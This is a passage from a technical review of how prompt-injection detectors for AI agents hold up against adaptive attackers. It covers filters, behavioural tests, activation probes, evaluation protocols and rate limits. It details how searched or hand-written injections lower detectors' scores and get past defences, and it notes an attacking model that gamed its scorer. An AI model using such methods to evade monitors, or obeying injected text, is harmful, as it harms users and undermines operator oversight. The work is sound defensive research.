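But even eight attempts may be more than an outsider gets on a live system. The benchmark returned the agent to the same starting point each time and gave the search a detailed record of what went wrong. Someone who plants text on a web page may get one try and no response, so the closest figure for that case is the first-attempt rate of 1.37%. An attacker could rehearse on a downloaded filter first, but the attack might not work against a different agent and filter. BrowseSafe-Adapt succeeded on 284 tasks against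 all seven agents, but it ran a separate search for each agent, so this result doesn't show how often an attack rehearsed on one agent works on another.

Hiding a filter's suspicion scores seems to offer limited protection when an attacker can see what the agent does. The search by Nasr and colleagues had access to these scores, which most operators would hide, but the human participants beat the filters without knowing they were there. Attackers who could watch only the agent's behaviour beat PIGuard in 50.0% of attacks on Qwen3-4B. None of these experiments tested how much protection hiding the agent's behaviour as well would give.

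Three of the four studies used small samples (80 cases, 40 cases and 84 texts), and the human competition used one case per filter. The exact rates and the ranking of the filters are therefore unreliable. The small samples cast less doubt on the general finding, because *BrowseSafe++* found the same pattern on 1,024 tasks with a different filter, agent and search.

Filters may still be worth having against attackers who don't adapt. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are easy to deploy and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard's detection rate of 94.53% supports this, since most of the benchmark's injections come from live websites. But the rate would probably be lower on unfamiliar attacks. The team trained the filter on other pages from the same collection, and had found those pages with an existing detector and a list of telltale phrases. These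 methods would tend to miss injections that read like ordinary text.

The benefit also has to outweigh the lost work. On first attempts, BrowseSafe-Guard reduced successful attacks by about 26 per 1,000 attacked tasks, but it also reduced completed tasks by about 66 per 1,000 when there was no attack. If one task in 100 contained an unadapted injection, an operator would lose roughly 250 completed tasks for every attack the filter prevented. The operator might accept that loss for an agent that can move money, but would be unlikely to for one that only summarises web pages. Against an attacker with eight attempts, the filter prevents about 186 successes per 1,000 attacked tasks, so at the same attack rate the operator would lose about 35 completed tasks per attack prevented.

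## Detectors that read a model's behaviour or internal state

A text filter scores words that the attacker chose, so the attacker can lower the score by choosing different words. Other detectors measure whether a text diverts a language model from a test task, or how it changes the numbers the model computes while reading. These signals depend on the model and the user's request as well as the text, so the attacker controls them only indirectly. An injection also has to affect the model to work, so developers hope the signals will stay high however the attacker words it. But an attacker who can find out how each rewording changes a signal can search for a wording that lowers it.

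### Two behavioural tests

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) builds on known-answer detection, which flags a text if it stops a model from repeating a secret key. The key is a random string of seven characters, and the model used for the test is usually not the one the detector protects.

Known-answer detection needs a model that is easy to divert, because a model that ignores an injection will still repeat the key. *BASIS* tried it with six ordinary models. The AUROC was about 0.98 with two of them, 0.61 with Llama 3.1 8B and exactly 0.500 with all three Qwen3 models. *BASIS* attributes the Qwen3 results to those models' resistance to injections, but Qwen3-32B followed 458 of 500 attacks on one task when its instructions were simplest. An AUROC of exactly 0.500 on every task suggests instead that the detector gave every text the same score.

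DataSentinel fine-tunes the test model to be easier to divert. The training simulates an attacker who looks for a text x that solves

minimise ℓ(k, g(x)) + α × ℓ(y, f(x))

Here g(x) is the test model's output, k the key, f(x) the protected model's output and y the output the attacker wants. The loss ℓ measures how far an output is from the desired one, and α weights the two terms against each other. The first term is small when the text passes the test, and the second is small when the attack works. The developer then trains the test model to leave the key out of its output on the resulting texts and include it on harmless ones, and repeats both steps for three rounds.

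Liu, Jia and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, using 100 harmless texts per task and 35,700 attacked texts in total. DataSentinel flagged at most one of the 100 harmless texts on any task and missed no more than 7% of the attacks in any setting. A check took 1.6 seconds, while the protected model took 15.3 seconds to do its task.

DataSentinel was also tested against three adaptive attacks, two written by hand and one that used gradients to optimise the whole text. The attacker knew everything about the detector except the key. DataSentinel still missed at most 6% of these attacks, except when the user and the attacker both wanted sentiment analysis and the attacker only wanted a different answer. It missed 87% of those. Such an attack needs no new instruction, so the text may contain nothing that diverts the test model.

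In MELON's second run, the neutral request is to summarise the tool outputs from the first run. That gives the agent no reason to send an email, for example, so if both runs make the same tool call, MELON attributes it to an instruction in the tool outputs. It might therefore raise a false alarm when the user has asked the agent to carry out a harmless to-do list that appears in those outputs.

Nasr and colleagues attacked both detectors. They tested DataSentinel on two tasks from its own evaluation, spam detection and sentiment analysis, and tried to make the model do one when the user had asked for the other. In that evaluation, DataSentinel had missed almost no attacks when the two tasks differed. The attacks got past the detector every time, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

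The reported near-perfect detection depended on how strong the attacker was. The original gradient search ran for 50 steps, a tenth of the usual number, while Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to write the attacks.

The automated search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases without any information about the defence and in 95% with full knowledge of its design, using an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B. Keeping the design secret therefore gave only a little protection. Human participants produced another 69 successful injections. The search had succeeded in 71% of cases against PIGuard, an ordinary text filter, though on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results therefore give no sign that MELON is harder to evade.

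### Probes on activations and attention

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its activations, and revises them layer by layer. The usual probe is a linear classifier that takes some of these numbers as input:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. To train the probe, a developer runs labelled texts through the model and fits w and b without changing the model. The probes Fomin tested on unfamiliar datasets were of this kind. A probe adds little computation because the model has to read the text anyway, but the operator needs access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models don't normally give.

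*BASIS* applies probes to attention instead. At each position in a text, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens read so far, which determines how much each token contributes to the head's result. *BASIS* takes the weights at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer, and computes for each head

ρ = attention to the instruction / (attention to the instruction + attention to the data)

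If a head places 0.3 of its attention weight on the operator's instruction, 0.6 on the data and 0.1 on formatting tokens, ρ is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. An injection tends to shift some heads' attention towards the data, which lowers their ρ.

The presence probe is trained on harmless and attacked texts to estimate whether a text contains an injection. The success probe is trained only on attacked texts, each labelled by whether the model's answer included the phrase the attacker asked for. With Qwen3-8B, the presence probe uses about ten attention heads and the success probe uses 100 to 300.

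The experiments cover six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and four tasks: sentiment analysis, translation, summarisation and reading comprehension. Each task has 2,000 harmless texts and 2,000 attacked ones, and a quarter of them are reserved for testing. The presence probe had an AUROC of 1.000 for every model and task.

That perfect score is weak evidence. All the static attacks in the experiment end with the same sentences, and the harmless texts come from standard language datasets, with none written to resemble attacks. A probe trained on one type of attack also had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other types, but the shared ending could explain that too.

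For predicting success, AUROC is the probability that a successful attack scores higher than a failed one, so harmless texts are not included. The success probe averaged 0.953 across the 24 combinations of model and task, ranging from 0.851 to 0.995. Using the presence score to predict success gave only 0.707, so knowing that a text contains an injection is a poor guide to whether the model will follow it. A single probe trained on all the texts to predict success averaged 0.949, so most of the improvement comes from training on success rather than from using two probes.

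*BASIS* blocks a text only if both scores exceed their thresholds, to avoid stopping tasks that the model would have completed correctly despite an injection. In sentiment analysis with the simplest instructions, 322 of 500 attacks on Qwen3-8B failed without any filter. The presence probe alone blocked all 322, while the two probes together blocked about 40. But using both probes let eight successful attacks through, while the presence probe alone would have let through none. The trade-off was much worse for Qwen3-32B in translation, where 18.8% of the static attacks succeeded despite the two probes with one set of instructions.

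### Successful and failed attacks

A detector can do well on a test set by catching attacks that would have failed anyway. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, therefore calculated AUROC separately for successful and failed attacks. They adapted five methods that read a model's internal state and applied them to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They ran 2,000 attacks on each model, and 800 succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. They compared both the successful and the failed attacks with the same 1,000 harmless prompts.

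| Detector | What it measures | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Loss of attention to the trusted instruction | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | Activations that indicate contact with an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | Resemblance of untrusted text to a system message, inside the model | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
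| J-Lens | Attack-related concepts in the activations | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | Activations that separate clean from injected prompts | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The first three detectors ranked successful attacks higher than failed ones on both models, and the other two ranked them lower. On Gemma, J-Lens was barely better than chance at telling successful attacks from harmless prompts.

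Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield and J-Lens respond to signs that the model has recognised an attack, and that these signs are strongest when the injection is blatant and the model rejects it. Attention Tracker is closer to measuring the attack's influence, since a model has to draw on the untrusted text to follow the instructions injected there.

A single AUROC would not have shown this difference. Over all the attacks on Qwen, PIShield had an AUROC of 0.793 and Attention Tracker 0.794. Each figure is an average of the detector's AUROCs on successful and failed attacks, weighted by each group's share of the attacks, and 40% of the attacks succeeded. If 10% had succeeded and the AUROCs for each group had stayed the same, PIShield would have led by 0.872 to 0.717. At 90%, Attention Tracker would have led by 0.923 to 0.663. An attacker who tests injections before using them keeps the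 ones that work, so the columns for successful attacks are a better guide to how a detector would perform against that attacker.

Attention Tracker may not be usable as a filter even where it scored best. Its AUROC there was 0.949, which, assuming equal-width bell curves, means it would catch about half of the successful attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Gupta and Tembey didn't set thresholds, so the actual rate is unknown. *BASIS* reports an AUROC of 1.000 for Attention Tracker at detecting injections, while its overall values in Gupta and Tembey's test are 0.794 and 0.707. The models and the implementation differ, but a gap this large is another reason to suspect that the *BASIS* test set was easy.

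The explanation in terms of recognition and influence is plausible but unproven. Successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording, length or source, any of which could affect the scores. The exposure probe doesn't fit the explanation neatly either, because it ranked successful attacks higher even though its training labels, like PIShield's, record whether an injection was present. Gupta and Tembey note, from earlier work by the exposure probe's developers, that recognition doesn't always lead to resistance. In 47.0% of 634 agent turns in which that probe had correctly flagged an injection, Qwen3-8B explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

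Gupta and Tembey replaced 53 failed attacks on Qwen and 234 on Gemma with revised versions that succeeded. All the revisions followed one recipe, so about 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma share a style that could have influenced the results. On Qwen only 7% do, and the detectors still divided into the same two groups. Gupta and Tembey revised the attacks in response to the target model's behaviour, never to a detector's score, so the revisions did not test whether an attacker could evade the detectors.

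A measure of influence can also raise false alarms when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. None of the four tasks in *BASIS* requires the model to follow an instruction in the data, so its experiments don't measure how often this happens.

### Optimised attacks on the probes

*BASIS* tested the probes against attacks optimised to make the model obey while lowering one probe's score. It generated these attacks with two automated search methods: GCG, which uses the model's gradients, and AutoDAN, which repeatedly selects and varies attacks in natural language. All the tests used Qwen3-8B, sentiment analysis and one set of instructions, with 50 optimised attacks per setting.

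| Probe targeted | Search | Attacks that worked without the filter | Of these, blocked | ASR with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (static attacks) | – | 50 of 500 | 47 | 0.6% |
| Success | GCG | 45 of 50 | 33 | 24% |
| Success | AutoDAN | 50 of 50 | 50 | 0% |
| Presence | GCG | 50 of 50 | 50 | 0% |
| Presence | AutoDAN | 49 of 50 | 49 | 0% |

The filter stopped every working attack in three of the four optimised settings, though zero successes out of 50 is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. In the fourth setting, 12 of the 50 attacks succeeded (24%, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 37%).

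The filter blocks a text only when both probes' scores are high, so an attack only has to get one score below its threshold. The attacks aimed at the presence probe were blocked, which means they never got its score low enough. The success probe doesn't explain why they failed, since adding it to the filter can only let more texts through. The presence probe resisted them, possibly because it is hard to evade or because the searches were weak.

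The attacker had a strong advantage in its access to the probes' scores, which an outsider would not normally have. But *BASIS* doesn't say how many steps or restarts each search was allowed. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on text unreliable, so a failed GCG search is only weak evidence that a better one would also fail. The searches may also have put too much weight on controlling the model. Without the filter, between 90% and 100% of the optimised attacks worked, compared with 10% of the static ones. An attacker might accept a lower success rate in return for lower probe scores.

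Adapting to a detector of this kind takes more resources than adapting to a text filter. An attacker can test attacks on a text filter with only a copy of the filter, but testing them on a probe also requires the model it reads and the operator's instructions, and the attacker has to run that model for every attempt. Someone who plants text in a web page may not have the probe, the model or the instructions, although many of the models in these experiments are free to download.

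*BASIS* found resistance to optimised attacks, but it tested only 200 of them, against one model on one task. DataSentinel also withstood most of its developers' adaptive attacks, but later failed against attacks found by a stronger search.

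## How to measure a detector against attackers who adapt

DataSentinel's two very different results came from two different attackers, so evaluators should describe the attacker before the search starts. They should also set the threshold and the criterion for a successful attack in advance. Otherwise they may adjust these, even unintentionally, to suit the result.

### Setting up the test

Evaluators first write down what the attacker knows about the detector, what response the attacker sees after each try, and how many tries are allowed. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for retraining agents on attacks, assumes an attacker who knows how the defence works and revises the text after each response. But the search-based attacker in its experiments had no instructions about PIPETTE and could learn about it only from the agent's behaviour, so it was weaker than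 the one the paper describes. Evaluators can easily supply this knowledge, as Nasr and colleagues did by giving their reinforcement-learning attacker the methods section of each defence's paper.

Each text submitted to the protected system counts as one try. Tries an attacker makes on a downloaded copy of the detector need a separate count, because the operator cannot observe or limit them.

The harmless texts go into two samples, one for setting the threshold and one for measuring the false-positive rate. All outputs from one task belong in the same sample, since near-copies in both samples would make the threshold look more reliable than it is. Once set, the threshold stays fixed.

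The attack goals also need splitting. On the development goals, the attacker can search freely and tune the method. The held-out goals then serve for two tests:

- **Transfer test:** the attacker rewrites the attacks developed earlier for each new goal and gets one try, with no further feedback.
- **Search test:** the attacker continues searching on each held-out goal until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

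The transfer test gives a fair true-positive rate and AUROC because nobody selected its attacks for getting past the detector on these goals. The search test does select for this, so nearly every winning attack gets past the detector, and the useful result is the attack success rate.

An attack succeeds only if it passes the detector and reaches its goal in the same run. A flagged text never reaches the model, so evaluators must rerun it with the detector off to learn whether it would have worked. They can then calculate the true-positive rate over working attacks only. *BrowseSafe++* sets the success check for each goal before testing any injection, which keeps evaluators from counting a near miss as a success. Automatic scores still need human review. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which showed nothing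 about the defence. They checked all their reported attacks by hand.

Results should count each goal equally. Suppose a search produces 200 attacks for one easy goal and five for each of nine others, and the detector catches 190 of the 200 and none of the other 45. The pooled true-positive rate is 78%, even though the detector misses every attack for nine of the ten goals. Averaging the rates for each goal gives 9.5%.

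### What the threshold does

An attacker can't change the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold, but the rate an operator accepts determines how far the attacker has to lower an attack's score. In the bell-curve model with d = 3, the average attack scores 3. At a 10% false-positive rate, the threshold is 1.28, so the attacker has to lower the average attack's score by 1.72. At 1%, the threshold is 2.33 and the required reduction is 0.67. At 0.1%, the threshold is 3.09, so the average attack already goes undetected.

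Evaluators should run the search separately at each threshold they report. If they can do only one run, the 1% threshold is more useful, because any attack that evades detection there also evades it at the higher threshold for 0.1%. The success rate at 1% is therefore a lower bound on the rate at 0.1%.

The threshold is itself an estimate. With 1,000 harmless texts, evaluators would set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate at the tenth-highest score, and the true rate would probably lie between 0.5% and 1.7%. For a 0.1% rate, they would set it at the highest score, and the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.37%. With 10,000 texts, the range for the 0.1% threshold narrows to between 0.05% and 0.17%.

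Attackers can influence the false-positive rate if the operator resets the threshold using live traffic. For example, if a rule flags the highest-scoring 1% of all traffic, sending many obvious attacks raises the threshold. The sample used to set the threshold should therefore contain only texts known to be harmless.

### The numbers to publish

No single measure covers the ranking, the threshold and the damage, so a report should give these together:

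| Figures | Measured on |
|---|---|
| AUROC, and AP at a stated prevalence | Static attacks |
| TPR at 1% and 0.1% FPR | Static attacks |
| The same figures after adaptation, at the same thresholds | Transfer test |
| Measured FPR, with the number of texts and tasks | Harmless texts not used to set the threshold |
| ASR with and without the detector | Search test |
| Success within 1, 10 and 100 tries, with and without the detector | Search test |
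| User tasks completed, with and without an attack | The whole system |

Average precision (AP) before and after adaptation must be calculated at the same reference prevalence, or a change in the share of attacks will look like a change in the detector's performance. Evaluators should also report when the attacker's search stops, because AUROC stays higher if the attacker stops revising a text as soon as it gets past the detector.

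The last row measures damage that the other figures don't. An attacker may plant an obvious injection just to get a useful document blocked. Flagging it is a true positive, but the user still loses the document. Under one static attack on Qwen3-4B, He and colleagues found that Prompt Guard cut the attack success rate from 46.2% to 0.2%. It also cut the share of user tasks completed under attack from 31.9% to 16.2%, because the system discards any flagged output in full.

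A curve of attack success against number of attempts lets readers apply the results to attackers who can make few attempts or many. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The single-attempt rate therefore predicts the rest of the curve poorly.

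Plotting the curve with and without the detector shows how many more tries attackers need when it is present. With the filter in *BrowseSafe++*, attackers needed less than eight times as many tries to succeed on 84.2% of tasks as they did without it. A matching curve for detection shows the share of working attacks that the detector still flags after each number of tries on the development goals.

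### How many texts a test needs

The Horizon-Labs detector flagged none of the 339 clean AgentDojo outputs in Liu's test, but its true false-positive rate may not be zero. If the true rate is f and the outputs are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n texts is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

f ≈ 3/n

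The detector flagged none of the 339 outputs, so by the statistical rule of three, the upper limit on its true flag rate is about 0.9%. It flagged 0.7% of τ-bench's 1,533 outputs, which is within that limit.

Evaluators can claim a false-positive rate below 0.1% if a detector raises no false alarms on about 3,000 harmless texts. But a detector with a true rate of 0.02% has a 45% chance of failing this test by raising at least one. With 10,000 texts, evaluators can allow up to four false alarms and still make the claim, and the same detector would pass about 95% of the time.

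These limits assume independent texts, but the 339 outputs come from only 97 tasks. If a detector flags one record from a user's calendar, it may well flag the next one too. A standard correction divides the number of texts by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the average number of outputs per task and ρ is the correlation between the verdicts on two outputs from the same task. Here m is 3.5. If ρ were 0.2, the 339 outputs would carry as much information as about 226 independent ones, and the limit would rise from 0.9% to 1.3%. The share of tasks stopped is simpler to handle, because each task counts once. No stopped tasks out of 97 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

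When a detector raises some false alarms, evaluators can calculate a 95% interval for its false-positive rate with a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks. They draw 97 tasks at random with replacement, keep every output from each one, and calculate the rate. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Liu used this method for the share of tasks stopped, and PIGuard's 59.8% has an interval from 51% to 70%. The bootstrap is useless when a detector raises no false alarms, because every resample also contains none and the interval runs from zero to zero.

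Confidence intervals for attack success rates should be computed by resampling the attackers' goals, because a hundred rewordings of one attack are closer to one observation than to a hundred. With 400 independent goals, a success rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 55%, which is about a third as wide as it would be with 40 goals.

### When a search finds nothing

A search for attacks that evade a detector may fail because the detector is strong or because the search is weak. Nasr and colleagues point out that evaluators can never prove a defence robust, and can only try hard to break it and fail.

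The simplest check is to run the same search with no defence. He and colleagues did this for agents retrained with PIPETTE, using a tree search and a genetic search with about 250 attempts for each of 40 tasks. These are the attack success rates:

| Agent | Tree search, original agent | Tree search, retrained | Genetic search, original agent | Genetic search, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5% | 0% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
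| Qwen3.6 27B | 40.0% | 2.5% | 70.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 50.0% | 5.0% | 92.5% | 10.0% |

The zero in the first row is the least informative result in the table. The tree search beat the original Llama agent on only three of 40 tasks, and no successes in 40 after retraining is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, so the retraining may have made no difference there. On GPT-OSS, the genetic search succeeded on 37 tasks before retraining and four afterwards, which is strong evidence that the retraining helped against that search.

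The same genetic search succeeded in 12.5% of cases against Meta SecAlign on the small Llama model, whereas Nasr and colleagues had broken the 70-billion-parameter version in 96% of cases. The two versions may differ in robustness, but a search that succeeds against an undefended agent only 17.5% of the time could not have shown a failure rate near 96%. He and colleagues used a model with only four billion parameters to write the attacks, and they acknowledge that a larger budget might succeed more often.

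It also helps to run the search on a detector that other researchers have already beaten, such as Prompt Guard. If the search fails there too, its failure against a new detector is only weak evidence that the new detector is robust. If the curve of success rate against tries is still rising when the budget ends, the final success rate is only a lower bound. A flat curve is more reassuring, although it can also mean that the search keeps revising one bad idea. To avoid this, *BrowseSafe++* groups the attacks it has tried by strategy, favours groups it has explored less, and periodically starts again from the original injection.

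Human testers should also attack the detector, because they succeeded in scenarios where the automated search failed. Nasr and colleagues advise companies to tell these testers exactly which defences are in place. They ask academics who develop defences to spend time attacking them by hand, and to publish them in a form that others can easily test.

### Retraining on the attacks found

After a search finds working attacks, the developer can retrain the detector on them. Whether this helps may depend more on the variety of the attacks than on their number. The best evidence comes from He and colleagues, who retrained agents rather than detectors.

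They used two existing attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, and their own tool, PIPETTE-Red, to collect attacks that worked on two small models. They retrained each model on each collection, using either reinforcement learning (RL) or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to copy the actions it takes when there is no attack. They then tested the retrained models with three attacks not used in training. The table gives the highest of the three success rates, with the number of training attacks in brackets.

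| Model and training | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 27.5% (4,282) | 47.5% (7,132) | 20.0% (8,299) |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 15.0% (4,282) | 12.5% (7,132) | 2.5% (8,299) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RL | 25.0% (1,671) | 27.5% (1,783) | 10.0% (2,112) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 15.0% (1,671) | 20.0% (1,783) | 5.0% (2,112) |

PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models but gave weaker protection in three of the four comparisons. Those three gaps were eight, one and two of the 40 test tasks. Even the largest could arise by chance about one time in ten if the two results were independent. If each comparison were a coin toss, PISmith would do worse in at least three of the four 31% of the time. The evidence that a larger collection can be worse is therefore weak. The evidence for PIPETTE-Red is stronger, because it gave the lowest rate in all four rows. It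 also had the largest collection, so a large collection is not harmful in itself.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that simple attacks had already succeeded on all 40 tasks against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The percentages therefore describe tasks already known to be vulnerable, not typical tasks.

He and colleagues attribute the differences partly to repetition. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it can earn its reward by using the same trick on task after task. The older tools try to encourage variety, but RL-Hammer measures variety by comparing wording, and it satisfied those measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

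PIPETTE-Red rewards new techniques instead. A language model explains how each successful attack redirects the agent, and the system breaks these explanations down into a "dictionary" of recurring techniques. A second model grades, from 0 to 1, how fully the known techniques explain a new attack. The extra reward is

reward = success × (1 − grade)

where success is 1 if the attack works and 0 otherwise. A reworded version of a known trick earns almost nothing. On one set of unseen attacks against Qwen3-4B, the average grade was about 0.60 with PIPETTE-Red's dictionary and 0.20 with RL-Hammer's. He and colleagues have not checked the grades against human judgement, and they don't claim that low variety is the only cause of weak protection.

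The lesson about variety probably applies to detectors too, because a text classifier can also learn the wording of its training attacks. A developer should group attacks by technique, leave some techniques out of training, and test on those. The size of the effect may differ for detectors, because the attacks in these collections had to work on an agent but didn't have to get past a detector. The developer would need attacks that do both.

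Retraining also harms a detector differently than it harms an agent. A retrained agent can learn to ignore an injection and still use the text around it, or it can learn to give up on tasks. After fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, the Llama agent completed 15.5% of attack-free tasks, down from 40.2%. A retrained detector is more likely to flag too many harmless texts, especially if the new attacks read like ordinary notes. The developer therefore has to recalibrate the threshold on harmless data before comparing detection rates.

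After retraining, the search has to run again on the new detector, with goals that weren't used in the retraining. He et al. ran one round and note that it can't reveal weaknesses that appear only after retraining. Nasr et al. draw a similar lesson from image classifiers, where training against a fixed set of attacks quickly failed and only training that kept generating new attacks gave meaningful robustness.

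### Defences outside the model

Some defences check the agent's actions instead of the text it reads. Progent, for example, checks every tool call against rules about what the agent may do. Such defences give no suspicion score, so evaluators can't compute an AUROC, but they can still measure how often attacks succeed, how much legitimate work the defence prevents, and how attack success changes with more tries.

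In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds this kind of defence, proposed a protocol for testing it. The attacker knows the rules and can try to disguise where data came from, persuade the user to approve an action, or leak information through side channels. Evaluators report how often attacks succeed, how many tasks the agent completes compared with an undefended one, how often the system asks the user for approval, and how much extra computation it uses.

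They tried the protocol on Progent with a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, and an adaptive attack aimed at the language model that updates Progent's rules.

| AgentDojo environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

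An attacker who knows the defence can always use the standard attack instead, so if the adaptive attack succeeds less often, that is a sign it was weak. Taking the more successful attack in each environment gives a mean success rate of 4.8%. Narisetty and colleagues accept that their low figure may reflect a weak attack, and suggest that disguising the instruction also made the agent less likely to follow it. The office environment provides no evidence about Progent, because the attack never worked there even without a defence.

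Across three runs of the whole test, the adaptive mean varied by only 0.04 percentage points. This shows that the test is repeatable on the same tasks, but other tasks could give different results. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

### Making tries expensive

An operator can also make the attacker's search slower or less informative. Hiding suspicion scores is easy, but it does little if the attacker can download the detector or watch what the agent does. A limit of ten queries a day would spread a 250-query search over 25 days. But the median successful search by Nasr and colleagues took 21 to 46 queries, depending on the filter, and would take only three to five days under that limit.

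The effectiveness of account bans depends heavily on how good the detector is. Suppose the operator bans an account after three flagged texts. If the detector catches each version of an attack with an independent probability of 0.99, the attacker has a 3% chance of getting one past it before the ban. At 0.75, the chance rises to 58%. An attacker who can easily open new accounts can start again after each ban.

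Bans also affect harmless users. At a 1% false-positive rate, someone who sends 200 harmless texts has about a 32% chance of reaching three flags. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, that chance is about 0.1%. An operator could block texts at one threshold and count flags towards a ban only at a much higher one.

Bans work best when the attacker needs an account, such as a user who types injections directly or a marketplace seller who writes them into product names. When the injection arrives in an email or a web page, the account belongs to the victim. The operator can block the sender or the website instead, but an attacker can often replace those easily.

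Nasr and colleagues and He and colleagues ran their automated searches without daily limits or bans, so evaluators can still only calculate how much these measures help. They could test this by running the same search with the operator's limits in force and publishing both results. The unrestricted result would still apply to an attacker who practices elsewhere without those limits.
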